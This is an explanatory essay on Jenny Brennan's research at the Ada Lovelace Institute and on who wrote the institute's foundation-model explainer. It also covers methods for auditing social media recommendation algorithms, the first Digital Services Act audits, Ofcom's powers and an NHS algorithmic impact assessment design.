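# Jenny Brennan's work at the Ada Lovelace Institute, and the institute's explainer "What is a foundation model?"

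## Who Jenny Brennan is and what Brennan wrote

Jenny Brennan researches how to inspect and assess algorithmic systems, meaning software that makes or informs decisions, together with the people and procedures around it. Until March 2023 Brennan was a Senior Researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a UK research body that studies how data and artificial intelligence (AI) affect people and society. Four months later the institute published *What is a foundation model?* (2023), an explainer for policymakers and general readers. Some accounts credit the explainer to Brennan. The institute's own credits do not support that, but they don't quite rule out that Brennan contributed.

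An algorithm audit is a check on an algorithmic system, and the term covers two kinds. A bias audit is a narrow test of one hypothesis, usually from outside. A regulatory inspection is a broad check of whether the system complies with rules, usually by a regulator with legal powers. This distinction comes from *Examining the Black Box* (2020), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK, a charity whose volunteer data scientists help social organisations. An algorithmic impact assessment is a study of how a system may affect, or has affected, people and society. A foundation model is an AI model, trained on broad data, that developers can use for many tasks and build into many applications.

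### The Ada Lovelace Institute

The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that funds research on education, welfare and justice, set up the institute in 2018 and committed £5 million to it over five years. In its launch announcement, the foundation asked the institute to bring different voices into the debate on data and AI, build evidence on how these technologies affect society and groups within it, and promote ethical practice. At the time, the press was widely covering Cambridge Analytica's alleged use of Facebook data, and a self-driving car had just killed a pedestrian for the first time. Colette Bowe, a trustee of the foundation, complained that public scrutiny often comes only when something "goes wrong", and wanted the institute to start the conversation earlier. Brennan's later work fits that aim, since some of the methods it covers are for use before a system goes live.

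The Ada Lovelace Institute's founding partners included the Alan Turing Institute, the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Wellcome Trust and techUK, the membership association for British technology companies. On its *About* page, the institute describes its mission as making data and AI "work for people and society", with the benefits distributed justly and equitably.

Nuffield remains the main funder. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Our funders* page also lists the Arts and Humanities Research Council, Luminate and the Health Foundation. The institute describes itself as independent of government and industry. It takes no money from technology companies, but it sometimes takes public money for particular projects. *AI assurance?* (2023), a survey of ways to assess AI risks, had support from a research programme of the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. The money came through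 UK Research and Innovation, the public research funder, which also supplied the initial hypotheses and asked for particular outputs. The institute printed a disclaimer that the findings do not represent the department's views. This arrangement seems fairly ordinary for a policy institute, but it is relevant here because, of the institute's reports, this one credits Brennan most clearly.

The Ada Lovelace Institute still plans to work on Brennan's topic after Brennan's departure. Its *Strategy 2025-28* lists inadequate tools and incentives for evaluating the impact of AI among the main obstacles to its mission, and the institute promises to help develop and pilot evaluation methods in the public sector.

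### Brennan's post and career

Brennan led the Ada Lovelace Institute's work on ethics and accountability in practice, according to the institute's staff profile. Before moving into policy, Brennan worked in data engineering at Twitter and at Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people found start-ups. Brennan also advised early-stage companies on products ranging from AI personal assistants to software that teaches children to code. A guest-author biography on the technology news site VentureBeat gives the same role and research area.

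In the directory of the A+ Alliance, a network that campaigns for accountability in algorithmic decision-making, Brennan describes a recent focus on impact assessment and audit, and on connecting computer scientists' and policymakers' discussions of them. The two groups used the same words for different things, so there was a gap to address.

By April 2024 a Jenny Brennan was at Google DeepMind, where she was one of three lead authors on *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024). This is very probably the same person, since the name and field match. A small link between the two jobs is that William Isaac of Google DeepMind, a senior author on that paper, had commented on the draft of a 2019 institute post that appears on Brennan's profile.

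### Which works carry Brennan's name

The institute publishes most of its reports under its own name, so finding out what Brennan wrote means checking bylines, acknowledgements, and the "featured work" on staff profiles.

*AI assurance?* is the only institute report that names Brennan as its author. Its acknowledgements credit the text to Brennan, with substantive contributions from Lara Groves, Elliot Jones and Andrew Strait. Even this report's preferred citation names only the institute, so anyone relying on citations would not find Brennan's name.

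Brennan is the fourth of four authors on a second work, *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023), which studied how commercial AI labs involve members of the public in developing their systems. Between September 2022 and January 2023, Groves led interviews with nine practitioners at AI companies and three outside experts, supported by Brennan and Aidan Peppin. The team found a piecemeal approach that gave participants no power over decisions.

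*Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2021), a survey of ways to audit social media platforms, lists Aneesh Pappu as lead author in its acknowledgements and credits Brennan, Strait, Jones and Imogen Parker with substantive contributions. Brennan's profile omits this report, which matters for the explainer because it shows that the profile is not a full list of Brennan's work.

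The profile lists two further works, both published by the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2022. *Algorithmic impact assessment* concerns healthcare, and Brennan presented it with Groves at a lunchtime lecture on 9 February 2022, according to techUK's *Event round-up*. The presentation suggests that Brennan had a substantial part in the report, but does not show who drafted what. *Getting under the hood of big tech* concerns auditing standards in the EU's Digital Services Act, and only the profile listing links it to Brennan.

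*Examining the Black Box* has no named author, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's page for it presents it as a joint report by the institute and DataKind UK. Brennan may well have contributed, since the report's subject matches the one in Brennan's directory entry almost word for word. Brennan is not among the people thanked, but this is weak evidence because writers do not usually thank themselves. Still, a matching subject does not establish authorship, so it is safest to treat the report as the work of the two organisations.

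| Work | Date | On Brennan's profile? | Brennan's role | Evidence for the role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Facial recognition* post, discussed below | 13 November 2019 | Yes | Probably the writer | Institute profile |
| *Examining the Black Box* | April 2020 | No | Unknown | None; the report is unsigned |
| *Technical methods for regulatory inspection* | 9 December 2021 | No | Substantive contributor | Report acknowledgements |
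| *Algorithmic impact assessment* | February 2022 | Yes | Presenter; share of the writing unknown | Institute profile and techUK |
| *Getting under the hood of big tech* | 15 March 2022 | Yes | Probably a writer | Institute profile |
| *Going public* | June 2023 | Yes | Fourth author; supported the interviews | Byline and methods section |
| *AI assurance?* | July 2023 | Yes | Author | Report acknowledgements |
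| *What is a foundation model?* | 17 July 2023 | No | None shown | None; the explainer is unsigned |
| *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations* | April 2024 | No | One of three lead authors | Byline |

The entries marked "probably" in the table rely on Brennan's profile. A listing there is decent evidence of real involvement, because where there is independent evidence about a listed work, it shows Brennan as an author or a presenter.

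### Who wrote the explainer

The explainer has no byline, acknowledgements or suggested citation. The closest thing to a formal citation is a footnote in the Ada Lovelace Institute's October 2023 review, *Foundation models in the public sector*, which credits the explainer to the institute. *AI assurance?* shows that the institute cites itself this way even when one person wrote the text, so the footnote does not establish whether the explainer had a single author.

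A better clue is that the explainer is the only work featured on the Ada Lovelace Institute's staff profile of its interim communications manager, who focused on editorial and digital work. This person had been a technical writer at the Open Data Institute and had worked in digital publishing for the National Health Service. Someone with that background could well have written a plain-language explainer, but they could just as easily have edited researchers' drafts or managed its publication.

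The explainer is missing from Brennan's profile and from the Ada Lovelace Institute's profile of Elliot Jones, a Senior Researcher whose featured work includes several pieces on foundation models. These omissions are only weak evidence that Brennan and Jones didn't contribute to it, because both profiles also omit the 2021 inspection report, to which they both contributed.

*Going public* and *AI assurance?* also came out after Brennan had left, and Brennan's name is on both, so the explainer's publication date alone doesn't show whether Brennan helped write it.

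The footnotes are better evidence of when the research was done. Most of the explainer's dated web references have access dates in June and early July 2023, and the latest is 11 July, six days before publication. The bulk of the research was therefore done about three months after Brennan left. Nine of the 55 notes have access dates in March 2023 or earlier, mainly for announcements of products built on GPT-4 and material on regulating general-purpose AI. So some of the groundwork overlapped with Brennan's last weeks at the institute, though anyone there could have done it. The explainer also draws on an earlier institute post about the general-purpose AI supply chain by Küspert, Moës and Dunlop.

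The explainer is an institutional text, quite possibly written by several people, and Brennan is unlikely to have been its main author. Brennan may have made a small early contribution, but there is no evidence of one. The correct credit is to the Ada Lovelace Institute.

### Sorting out "facial recognition"

The earliest work on Brennan's profile is *Facial recognition: defining terms to clarify challenges* (2019), a short post from the Ada Lovelace Institute. The post points out that people use the term "facial recognition" for very different things, such as unlocking a phone, checking a shop's security footage against a list of suspected shoplifters, estimating a customer's age at a self-checkout, and passing through an airport e-passport gate. It separates these uses by task, data, deployment and purpose.

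The tasks come first:

- **Detection** finds a face in an image.
- **Clustering** groups pictures of the same face without any record of whose face it is, as someone might do with photographs of a football crowd.
- **Matching** compares a face with a stored collection, such as a police watchlist.
- **Identification** compares a face with one particular identity, either to check someone else's belief (is this our suspect?) or the person's own claim (is this the owner of the phone?).
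- **Classifying** estimates a characteristic such as age, gender or expression.

Loose wording probably does the most harm when it describes software that classifies things. Unilever had used "emotion recognition" in job interviews in the UK. Such software classifies expressions, such as a smile or a frown, so accepting its name means accepting the highly contested claim that expressions reveal emotions.

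The main distinction under data is between probe images, the new pictures that go into a working system, and training data, the pictures developers used to build the model. With a probe image, people may want to know whether the camera was in a public place and how long the operator will keep the picture. With training data, the concern is representation, because the system may work less well on members of a group that appears too rarely. Both kinds of data involve people's faces, which they cannot easily replace the way they could a leaked password.

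Deployment covers where and how a system runs. Live use can lead to immediate action against someone, and when a system searches recorded footage, the people in it may not know about the search. Recognition is much harder on a street, where lighting and position vary constantly, than at an e-passport gate, where they are fairly predictable.

Purpose is about who uses the technology and for whom. Here the institute could draw on its own survey of public attitudes, which found that 77% of people were uncomfortable with shops using facial recognition to track customers and 76% were uncomfortable with its use in recruitment. People were more comfortable with its use by police or at airports. A single question about whether people "support facial recognition" would not have shown these differences.

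The institute leaves most of the policy consequences for the reader to work out. A ban on "facial recognition" that doesn't specify the task would cover phone unlocking as well as police watchlists. An official who defends street surveillance with accuracy figures from passport gates is using evidence from the wrong setting. Consent to one use is little evidence of consent to another, even if the software is identical.

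The vocabulary is also flawed. Biometrics engineers usually call a one-to-one comparison "verification" and keep "identification" for a search through many stored faces, which the post calls "matching". A policymaker who learned the terms from the post could misread a technical accuracy report. But the institute put the table of terms on GitHub, a site for shared software projects, and invited corrections.

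Five months later *Examining the Black Box* did the same for "audit" and "impact assessment", as did the 2023 explainer for "foundation model" and related terms. The similarity between the three could just as well reflect house style as a single writer's influence, because the institute names "driving clarity" in contested debates as one of the ways it has most impact.

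## How outsiders can inspect an algorithm, 2020 to 2022

By 2020, campaigners, academics and politicians were calling for "algorithm audits", but they often meant different things by the term. The Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK tried to clear this up in *Examining the Black Box*, published in April 2020. Over the next two years the institute turned to the practical questions of what evidence an inspector needs, how to collect it, and what legal powers this takes. Most of this work was about social media, because the EU and the UK were drafting laws to regulate it.

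### Two terms, four practices

The two organisations argued that people use the terms "algorithm audit" and "algorithmic impact assessment" for four different practices. Computer scientists borrowed "audit" from social science, where researchers send employers identical job applications under different names and compare the replies. Most other people think of a financial audit, a broad check of a company's books. "Impact assessment" is ambiguous too, since environmental assessments usually come before a project starts, while policy assessments often come after the policy takes effect.

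| Practice | Who usually does it | When | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias audit | Researchers and journalists | After launch | Whether the system is unfair in ways the auditor did not test |
| Regulatory inspection | Regulators and professional auditors | After launch, sometimes continuously | Harms that the rules do not cover |
| Algorithmic risk assessment | The system's creators or buyers | Before launch, sometimes continuing afterwards | What effects the system will actually have |
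| Algorithmic impact evaluation | Researchers and policymakers | After launch | Often, whether the algorithm or the policy around it made the difference |

The best-known bias audit is *Gender Shades*. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran photographs of people with a wide range of skin types through commercial face classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, and compared the gender each classifier assigned with the label on the photograph. The classifiers made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. When Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test a year later, all three companies had released new versions, and the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. (*Examining the Black Box* prints these figures as percentages, but they are percentage points. IBM's error rate, for example, fell from 34.7% to 17.0%.) Raji and Buolamwini thought it helped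 that the audit named the companies and tested several competitors at once.

A bias audit tests a single hypothesis, so *Gender Shades* could not show how well the classifiers estimate age or whether anyone should use them. Most auditors also test only once or twice, while companies keep updating their systems.

In a regulatory inspection, the inspector might run bias tests, read documents, interview developers and watch how staff use the system. An inspection requires either legal powers or the company's cooperation, and in 2020 no regulator had a developed method. The UK Information Commissioner's Office was drafting a framework for data protection, but that framework may not suit high-frequency trading or content moderation.

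Canada already required risk assessments for algorithms used in its federal government. Officials fill in an online questionnaire on topics such as the stakes of a decision and how vulnerable the affected people are, and the resulting risk level determines what else they have to do. Nobody had published a case study showing whether this changed any decisions. The institute later designed its own assessment for healthcare.

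The example of impact evaluation was a Stanford study of a tool that gives risk scores to children referred to the welfare office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The researchers compared outcomes before and after the tool was introduced. They found that decisions to investigate a family had become moderately more accurate, decisions not to investigate had become slightly less accurate, and there were no large or consistent differences between racial groups. But they evaluated the tool together with the policy around it, so the comparison could not isolate the algorithm's effect. Other reviews of the tool disagreed, and some critics worried that the study would encourage more automated decisions about children.

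The four categories seem to have been useful. By the Ada Lovelace Institute's own account, five campaign groups adopted "inspection" in place of "audit" in a joint briefing, and the Competition and Markets Authority cited the institute's report with DataKind UK. But "audit" is still ambiguous, as EU law now uses it for a broad compliance check.

### What evidence an inspector needs

In August 2020 the institute and Reset, an initiative that works for better regulation of digital markets, held a workshop on COVID-19 misinformation with regulators, researchers and campaigners. In the briefing that followed in November, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inspecting algorithms in social media platforms*, the hosts divided the evidence for an inspection into three kinds:

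- **Policies:** what the platform counts as harmful, and what it intends to do about it.
- **Processes:** how staff and software carry out the policy, including which languages the moderation teams cover and how much the company spends.
- **Outcomes:** what actually happens, such as how many removals a human reviews and how many users appeal.

An inspector needs to examine a platform's policies, processes and results, because a platform can have a good policy and bad results. The campaign group Avaaz looked at 100 pieces of coronavirus misinformation on Facebook and found that 41% still had no warning label, although Facebook's fact-checking partners had debunked 65%. Nobody could have learned this from Facebook's policies. The figures don't show whether the software, a shortage of staff or the labelling rules were at fault, so an inspector would also have to look at the process.

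The workshop participants listed several ways to get this evidence, including internal documents, the company's own figures, staff interviews, access to code, and tests that the inspector sets. All of them depend partly on the company. A company can alter the data it supplies or choose which figures to report. Interviewing engineers is probably a faster way to understand a system than reading its code, but employees may feel pressure from their employer, and even engineers may not fully understand how the system behaves.

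The institute and Reset therefore recommended a regulator that could compel inspections, fine companies that withhold evidence, and bring in outside experts. They recognised that large companies might capture such a regulator through lobbying, and that a government might use its powers to suppress speech. The workshop didn't explore solutions to these problems. This omission matters because an official who can inspect how a platform moderates speech can also press it to moderate differently.

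### Six ways to test a platform

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021) is the most practical of these publications. Pappu, Brennan and their colleagues described six methods, most of which academics and journalists had developed without legal powers. To see how the methods differ, suppose that Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, wants to know whether a video platform recommends harmful videos to children.

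Ofcom could start with a code audit, reading the platform's code or running it on chosen inputs. This might reveal what the recommender is designed to maximise, such as viewing time, and whether it uses the viewer's age. It is very unlikely to reveal a line of code that makes the system show children harmful videos, because this behaviour usually emerges when the code runs on real data. Large platforms also have so much code that individual engineers rarely understand all of it. Pappu and colleagues suggest asking for pseudocode, a plain-English description of each step, and checking it against the real code where necessary. Code audits can still find serious faults. One audit of DNA-matching software found an undisclosed function that dropped data and could wrongly include people whose DNA did not match.

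A user survey would ask children, or their parents, what the platform has shown them. It requires nothing from the platform and can point to problems worth investigating. But children may forget what they watched, or give the answer they think the researcher wants.

In a scraping audit, Ofcom would write a program to collect what the platform displays, such as the top results for a search about extreme dieting. Ofcom could then calculate what share was harmful. But a scraper often collects only what appears on the public site or in a single researcher's account, so it would miss recommendations tailored to a particular child. Small changes to a page's layout can also break the scraper.

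An API audit avoids some of this trouble. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program request data from another. With the right powers, Ofcom could make the platform build a private API that returns the recommendations shown to a sample of anonymous users, along with their ages. This data would probably be the best evidence of how common the problem is, if the API returns the same videos users see in the app. Ofcom would have to check that separately, perhaps by scraping.

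Sock puppets are programs that pose as users. Ofcom could create accounts for 13-year-olds and for adults, give them the same viewing habits and compare their recommendations. The hard part is making sure the platform treats a puppet as a child, because the platform may infer age from behaviour without disclosing the result. Researchers who studied housing adverts had a similar problem with race and gender. They trained each puppet by having it visit websites popular with the relevant group, then checked whether it was shown other adverts typical of that group.

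In a crowd-sourced audit, real people report what they see or install software that records it. The Markup, a news organisation, paid more than 2,000 Americans to install its Citizen Browser, which collected what Facebook and YouTube showed them. Real children's feeds would be better evidence than a puppet account's. But researchers had made such tools work only on desktop computers, a serious limitation if the children mostly use phones. A representative panel is expensive, and recording what children watch raises privacy concerns.

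Ofcom would do best to combine these. A survey could suggest which kinds of video to look for, an API could show how often children receive them, and a small panel could confirm that the API data matches real feeds.

### Why outside observation cannot prove the cause

If the panel showed that children's feeds contain twice as many harmful videos as adults' feeds, the recommendation algorithm would be only one possible cause. Children may search for different things, follow different accounts or have friends who share such videos. The platform's moderation software may also be worse at catching the kinds of harmful video that children watch.

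Omitted-variable bias occurs when something the auditor did not measure explains some or all of a difference. It affected a study that scraped TaskRabbit and Fiverr, two sites where people hire freelancers, to find out whether a worker's race or gender was associated with their position in the search results. The researchers couldn't get data on location. Customers may reasonably prefer someone nearby, and in segregated cities location is correlated with race. The Markup gave a similar warning about its own findings, because a person's friends affect their Facebook feed.

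Sock puppets come closer to an experiment, because the auditor can change a puppet's apparent age and keep everything else the same. If many matched pairs of accounts receive different recommendations, the platform's response to age is very probably the cause. Pappu and colleagues warn that auditors who only observe outputs can't claim that the recommendation algorithm caused a difference between groups. This seems slightly too strict for a well-designed sock-puppet test, but it still wouldn't show which part of the platform was responsible. The Ada Lovelace Institute noted in its *Response to the Competition and Markets Authority call for information* (2021) that several algorithms may influence one outcome, which makes it hard to decide whether to inspect a single algorithm or the whole platform.

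The most direct way to settle the matter would be to change the recommendation algorithm for a random group of users and compare their feeds with everyone else's. Only the platform can do that, although a regulator might be able to order it to do so.

Ofcom may not need to prove the cause of a problem at first. Pappu and colleagues point out that it's easier to establish that a problem exists than to explain it. If the law requires a platform to protect children from certain videos, evidence that children regularly receive them is a strong start. The cause becomes more important when Ofcom has to decide what the platform should change.

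### Brennan's case for inspection powers

Brennan states her own view most clearly in *Why Ofcom needs clear powers to audit Big Tech's algorithms*, a New Statesman article from the week in December 2021 when a parliamentary committee reported on the draft Online Safety Bill. People wanted different things from the bill, such as child safety, free speech or protection from harassment. Brennan argued that none of these was achievable unless Ofcom could examine the platforms' algorithms, because it would not otherwise know whether the platforms were obeying the law.

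Brennan gave two examples of findings from inspections. The Markup found that Facebook was still recommending anti-vaccine groups after saying it had stopped. Researchers using sock puppets found that Instagram suggested accounts full of distressing photographs of dangerously thin women to users who seemed keen to lose weight. Outsiders without legal powers made both discoveries, so the examples are better evidence for the methods than for the claim that Ofcom needed new powers. But Brennan also wanted legal protection and data access for journalists and academics, and expected regulators to need similar powers to deal with discriminatory hiring software and algorithmic price fixing.

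*Getting under the hood of big tech*, a March 2022 Ada Lovelace Institute post listed on Brennan's profile, discussed the EU's draft Digital Services Act. The draft provided for continuous monitoring by regulators, investigations of suspected violations, and annual compliance audits that platforms would pay for. None of these had an established method. Some EU lawmakers wanted auditors to follow "best industry practices", and the institute warned that platforms could set the standards for their own audits while lawmakers overlooked the work of academics and civil society.

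The institute also distinguished audits by who controls them. In a first-party audit, the platform examines itself, as Twitter did when it found that its algorithm amplified the political right more than the left in six of the seven countries it studied. In a second-party audit, the platform commissions someone else to examine it. A third-party audit is independent of the platform. The institute wanted all three, so that independent auditors could check what companies and their contractors reported.

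### What the Digital Services Act audits delivered

The EU adopted the Act later in 2022, and 19 providers of very large platforms and search engines published their first annual audit reports at the end of 2024. Holznagel (2025) reviewed most of these reports in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* and was critical of them. Seven of the eight social media platforms had hired one of the Big Four accounting firms. EY audited five, including Facebook and YouTube, while KPMG audited TikTok and Deloitte audited LinkedIn.

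The institute's warning about standards turned out to be largely right. When EY audited Facebook, it mostly copied its criteria from the text of the law and added Facebook's own definitions where the law was vague. Under its agreement with Meta, Facebook's owner, EY would not provide legal interpretations. Facebook could therefore define "timely" handling of complaints as within 72 hours, and EY assessed it against that definition.

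EY, KPMG and Deloitte also declined to give any opinion on the design, operation or monitoring of the platforms' algorithms. EY did inspect YouTube's code and documentation, but only to confirm that the main factors in its recommendations matched the ones YouTube had published. On wider risks such as disinformation, the auditors mostly checked whether the company had followed a procedure, and seldom whether its conclusions were right. In the Reset briefing's terms, they covered policies and processes but did little to examine outcomes.

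Some of the omissions were basic. The Act requires large platforms to offer a feed not based on profiling the user, and campaigners had complained that Facebook's version did not stay switched on. EY did not mention the problem, though a tester with an ordinary account could have checked for it. EY and KPMG also skipped several obligations that the European Commission was already investigating, including the duty to assess risks. Holznagel could find no legal basis for skipping them.

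These were first attempts at a new kind of audit, and later rounds may be better. But Chapman (2025) supports Holznagel's main complaint in *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, finding that the results depended on which firm did the audit and how it defined key terms. In January 2026, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues were still arguing in *Beyond the Checkbox* for algorithmic auditing as a way to strengthen compliance with the Act.

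### Ofcom's powers and researchers' access

The UK adopted Brennan's main recommendation in the Online Safety Act 2023. Under the Act, Ofcom can interview staff, enter premises to carry out audits, commission reports from outside experts, and require companies to demonstrate their algorithms. Platforms must also assess the risks of illegal content and, if children are likely to use them, the risks to children. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, point out that these assessments must specifically consider algorithms.

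The powers have not been enough to fix children's feeds. In *'We need a culture change!' Ofcom's 'significant intervention' on children's online safety*, Pearce (2026) reported for GB News that Ofcom criticised TikTok and YouTube in May 2026 for not going far enough to protect children. So the question about harmful videos is still open, more than four years after Pappu and colleagues described how to investigate it.

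Independent researchers have gained more from EU law than from UK law. The Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from large platforms to study serious risks. The European Commission adopted detailed rules for access to non-public data in July 2025, and researchers could apply from that October. That month the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get public data. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access. These decisions support the institute's 2021 argument that regulators should be able to punish platforms for disrupting independent audits.

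The Online Safety Act created no equivalent right, and only required Ofcom to report on researchers' access. In 2025, Parliament gave ministers the power to create an access scheme. Kira, Asser and colleagues complained to a parliamentary committee, in *Written evidence*, that most social media companies use intellectual property law to shield their algorithms from scrutiny. Albert argues in *What can the Digital Services Act do for you* that journalists and researchers still can't get the full evidence behind platforms' practices under the EU's system, and that some of the gaps are widening.

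### Can auditors be independent of the companies that pay them?

Under the Digital Services Act, the platform chooses and pays its annual auditor, so an auditor that hopes to keep the contract has a reason not to upset the platform. In their joint statement *A diverse auditing ecosystem is needed to uncover algorithmic risks*, AlgorithmWatch and the research group AI Forensics asked who would audit the auditors. Terzis and colleagues also worry that traditional audit firms will bring standard routines and tight timetables that displace the more ambitious tests researchers have developed.

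The Act requires auditors to be independent and technically expert, and bans fees that depend on the audit's result. These rules deal with the crudest conflict of interest, but an auditor may still want to please a client who can hire someone else. Companies also pay for their financial audits, which the institute and Reset cited as a precedent for inspecting commercially sensitive data. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because financial auditors work to detailed common standards and, as Chapman notes, the platforms' auditors had none.

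The best evidence against the objection is the audit of X, which shows that a paid auditor can be critical. X paid FTI Consulting, which is not one of the Big Four. FTI covered the risk assessment duties even though the Commission was investigating them, and reported that it had seen no evidence that X's assessments were robust and effective. Holznagel adds that X may simply have complied less than the others, and a single case can't show how most auditors will behave.

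Several proposals would reduce auditors' dependence on platforms. In 2021 the institute suggested that regulators vet and approve audit firms. In *Ensuring Digital Services Act Audits Deliver on Their Promise*, Ross, Pielemeier and Jahangir (2024) called for shared public principles and a system to train and accredit assessors. Zornetta (2026) cites a proposal for independent intermediaries, separate from the regulator, to verify platforms' data.

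It's hard to tell how much of the weakness in the first audits came from a wish to please clients. Audit firms facing a vague new law and possible liability might avoid interpreting the law or giving opinions on algorithms, whoever was paying. If so, changing who pays would not be enough, and auditors would also need criteria that the platforms had not written.

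## How developers can assess their own systems, 2022 to 2026

Outside inspectors usually examine a system after it is in use, when it may already have hurt someone and is expensive to change. Its developers can look for problems earlier, and they already have access to the code, data and colleagues that an inspector would have to request. But they are judging their own work, often with a launch date in mind. In a project for the National Health Service (NHS), the Ada Lovelace Institute tried to keep the advantages of self-assessment while letting patients and a committee challenge the results.

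### An impact assessment for NHS scans

The NHS AI Lab, which promoted the use of AI in England's health service, wanted to build a National Medical Imaging Platform, a large collection of X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans from across the country. Researchers and companies would be able to apply to use it to train or test AI models. In *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022), the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed requiring every applicant to first assess how its system might affect people and society.

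Lara Groves was the lead author. The acknowledgements credit Brennan with substantive contributions, along with Aidan Peppin, Andrew Strait and Deborah Raji, who had repeated the *Gender Shades* test. The team reviewed earlier work on impact assessments and interviewed 20 people, including clinicians and developers who might apply for the data. The team had little existing practice to learn from. In the techUK lecture, Brennan said that only Canada had used such assessments and that there was no standard method.

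Suppose a start-up wants MRI scans to train software that detects tumours in the heart. Its team would first meet for two to three hours to work through a form. They would write down the software's purpose, its inputs and outputs, and whom it affects. They would also consider some common ethical problems, such as whether the software could widen health inequalities, increase surveillance or be misused.

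Next, the team would describe the best and worst cases. The best case might depend on hospitals having a stable internet connection and training their doctors to use the software. For each possible harm, the team would note who is most at risk, how serious and urgent the harm is, how hard it would be to detect and fix, and what might reduce it.

The institute deliberately left out an overall risk score. The UK's medicines regulator already requires developers to sort medical devices into risk categories, mainly by the danger to individual patients. The institute wanted developers to consider groups as well, since software can be safe for most patients and still work badly for a minority. Without an overall score, the committee would have no common scale for comparing applications, but the institute thought the NHS might develop risk categories after seeing enough completed assessments.

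The form would then go to a data access committee. Its members could turn the start-up away at this stage if the team had skipped questions, written in jargon or described a severe risk to patients or clinicians.

If the start-up passed, it would present its software at a workshop modelled on a citizens' jury, in which members of the public hear evidence, ask questions and reach a judgement. The Lab would pay a panel of 25 to 30 patients and members of the public, mainly from under-represented groups, and 8 to 12 of them would attend each workshop. With help from two independent experts, they would discuss whether the start-up's scenarios were realistic and look for harms it had missed. An NHS note-taker would write an account of the discussion for the panel to check.

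In an earlier version of the design, applicants ran these workshops themselves. The institute changed this after learning in interviews that small companies wanted to involve patients but lacked the money and found it hard to recruit them. An applicant might also play down the panel's criticisms. With a separate account of the workshop, the committee could compare what the panel said with what the applicant put in its revised form.

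The Lab worried that it would receive too many applications to hold a workshop for each, and suggested prioritizing some. The institute replied that picking the riskiest applications in advance would mean guessing what the workshops would find. It recommended a workshop for every applicant that passed the first check, at least until the committee had some experience.

The committee would then decide whether to release the scans. It would have at least 11 members, including an independent chair, academics from several fields, two Lab staff and two patient representatives. They would consider, among other things, whether a patient affected by the software would find the start-up's plans for reducing harm reasonable.

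Finally, the Lab would publish the assessment. Some interviewees feared that publication would reveal commercial secrets or encourage applicants to write for public relations, so the form requires little technical detail. Applicants that failed the first check would not have to publish anything, although the public might learn a lot from their failures. It's unclear how open the published assessments would be, because under parts of the design, outsiders would have to request access to them. The start-up would update its assessment after any major change to the model or its purpose, and the committee could make continued access to the scans depend on a review.

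The committee would have some leverage because it would control data that developers want, but a start-up that could get its scans elsewhere could ignore it. The workshop panel could criticise the software but not vote on the application. The institute recognised that two patients among 11 committee members might struggle to be heard. The committee would also be part of the NHS and have no basis in law, so it could face political pressure or lose its funding. Nobody had shown that these assessments reduce harm. The institute called the evidence mainly theoretical and recommended a trial.

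### What happened to the NHS trial

The NHS planned a trial, but there are no published results, so the public can't tell how many developers completed an assessment, whether patients changed any designs, or whether the committee refused anyone. NHS England writes in *Governing the use of data for AI*, a web page last edited in February 2026, that the assessment "is being trialled" for access to national imaging data, such as the National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database. But a banner on the page marks the whole AI programme as completed, so the present tense is probably left over from an earlier version.

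The imaging platform may be part of the explanation, because it did not exist when the institute designed the assessment. Karpathakis, Pencheon and Cushnan (2024), in *Learning From International Comparators of National Medical Imaging Initiatives for AI Development*, still called it a proposal, although they had done their research in 2020 and 2021. They advised the Lab to start by explaining why the country needed the platform and which health needs it would meet. Cresswell, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A mixed methods formative evaluation of the United Kingdom National Health Service Artificial Intelligence Lab*, found that shifting objectives and limited capacity had made it hard for the Lab to expand its work. Either problem could have caused the trial to fade away, but neither study shows that it did.

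Even a successful trial on the COVID database would not have resolved the Lab's worry about the number of applicants. The database contains only chest images related to COVID-19, so it would probably attract far fewer applicants than a national collection covering many diseases.

### Public participation inside AI companies

In the NHS design, a public body would recruit the patients and run the workshops. *Going public* examined participation that AI companies have to organise themselves. In their 12 interviews, Groves and colleagues found that practitioners saw public participation as a way to make AI benefit society but had trouble putting it into practice. It was expensive, and the people who tried it were often scattered around the company. They worried about exploiting participants, and their employers had no incentive to be open about the work.

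They also found it hard to involve the public when a model had no clear context. A start-up making a tumour detector can talk to patients and doctors, but the developer of a general language model has no obvious group to consult.

Twelve interviews can identify obstacles but can't show how common they are. People who agree to talk about public participation are probably more interested in it than their colleagues, so the typical company may do even less than these interviews suggest.

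Brennan was also one of six authors of *Exploring public participation in commercial AI labs* (Groves, Strait and colleagues, 2023), a longer report that the institute published in December 2023. The report added that the companies had no shared terms or standards for public participation. It copies its definition of "foundation model" from the institute's explainer, but this doesn't show that Brennan wrote the definition.

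Consulting the public once also covers only part of a system's life. The NHS assessment, for example, takes place when a developer asks for data, which may be long after the developer chose what to build and long before a hospital uses the system. *AI assurance?*, Brennan's report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, is about assessing and reducing risks throughout an AI system's life.

### How Google DeepMind tests its models

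*Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models*, an April 2024 paper, describes how a large AI company assesses its own systems. One of its lead authors is a Jenny Brennan, whose only listed affiliation is Google DeepMind. No public document seems to confirm that this is the former institute researcher. But Google's 2023 technical report on its Gemini models also lists a J. Brennan as an author, so someone of that name was probably working with the company within a year of the researcher's departure from the institute.

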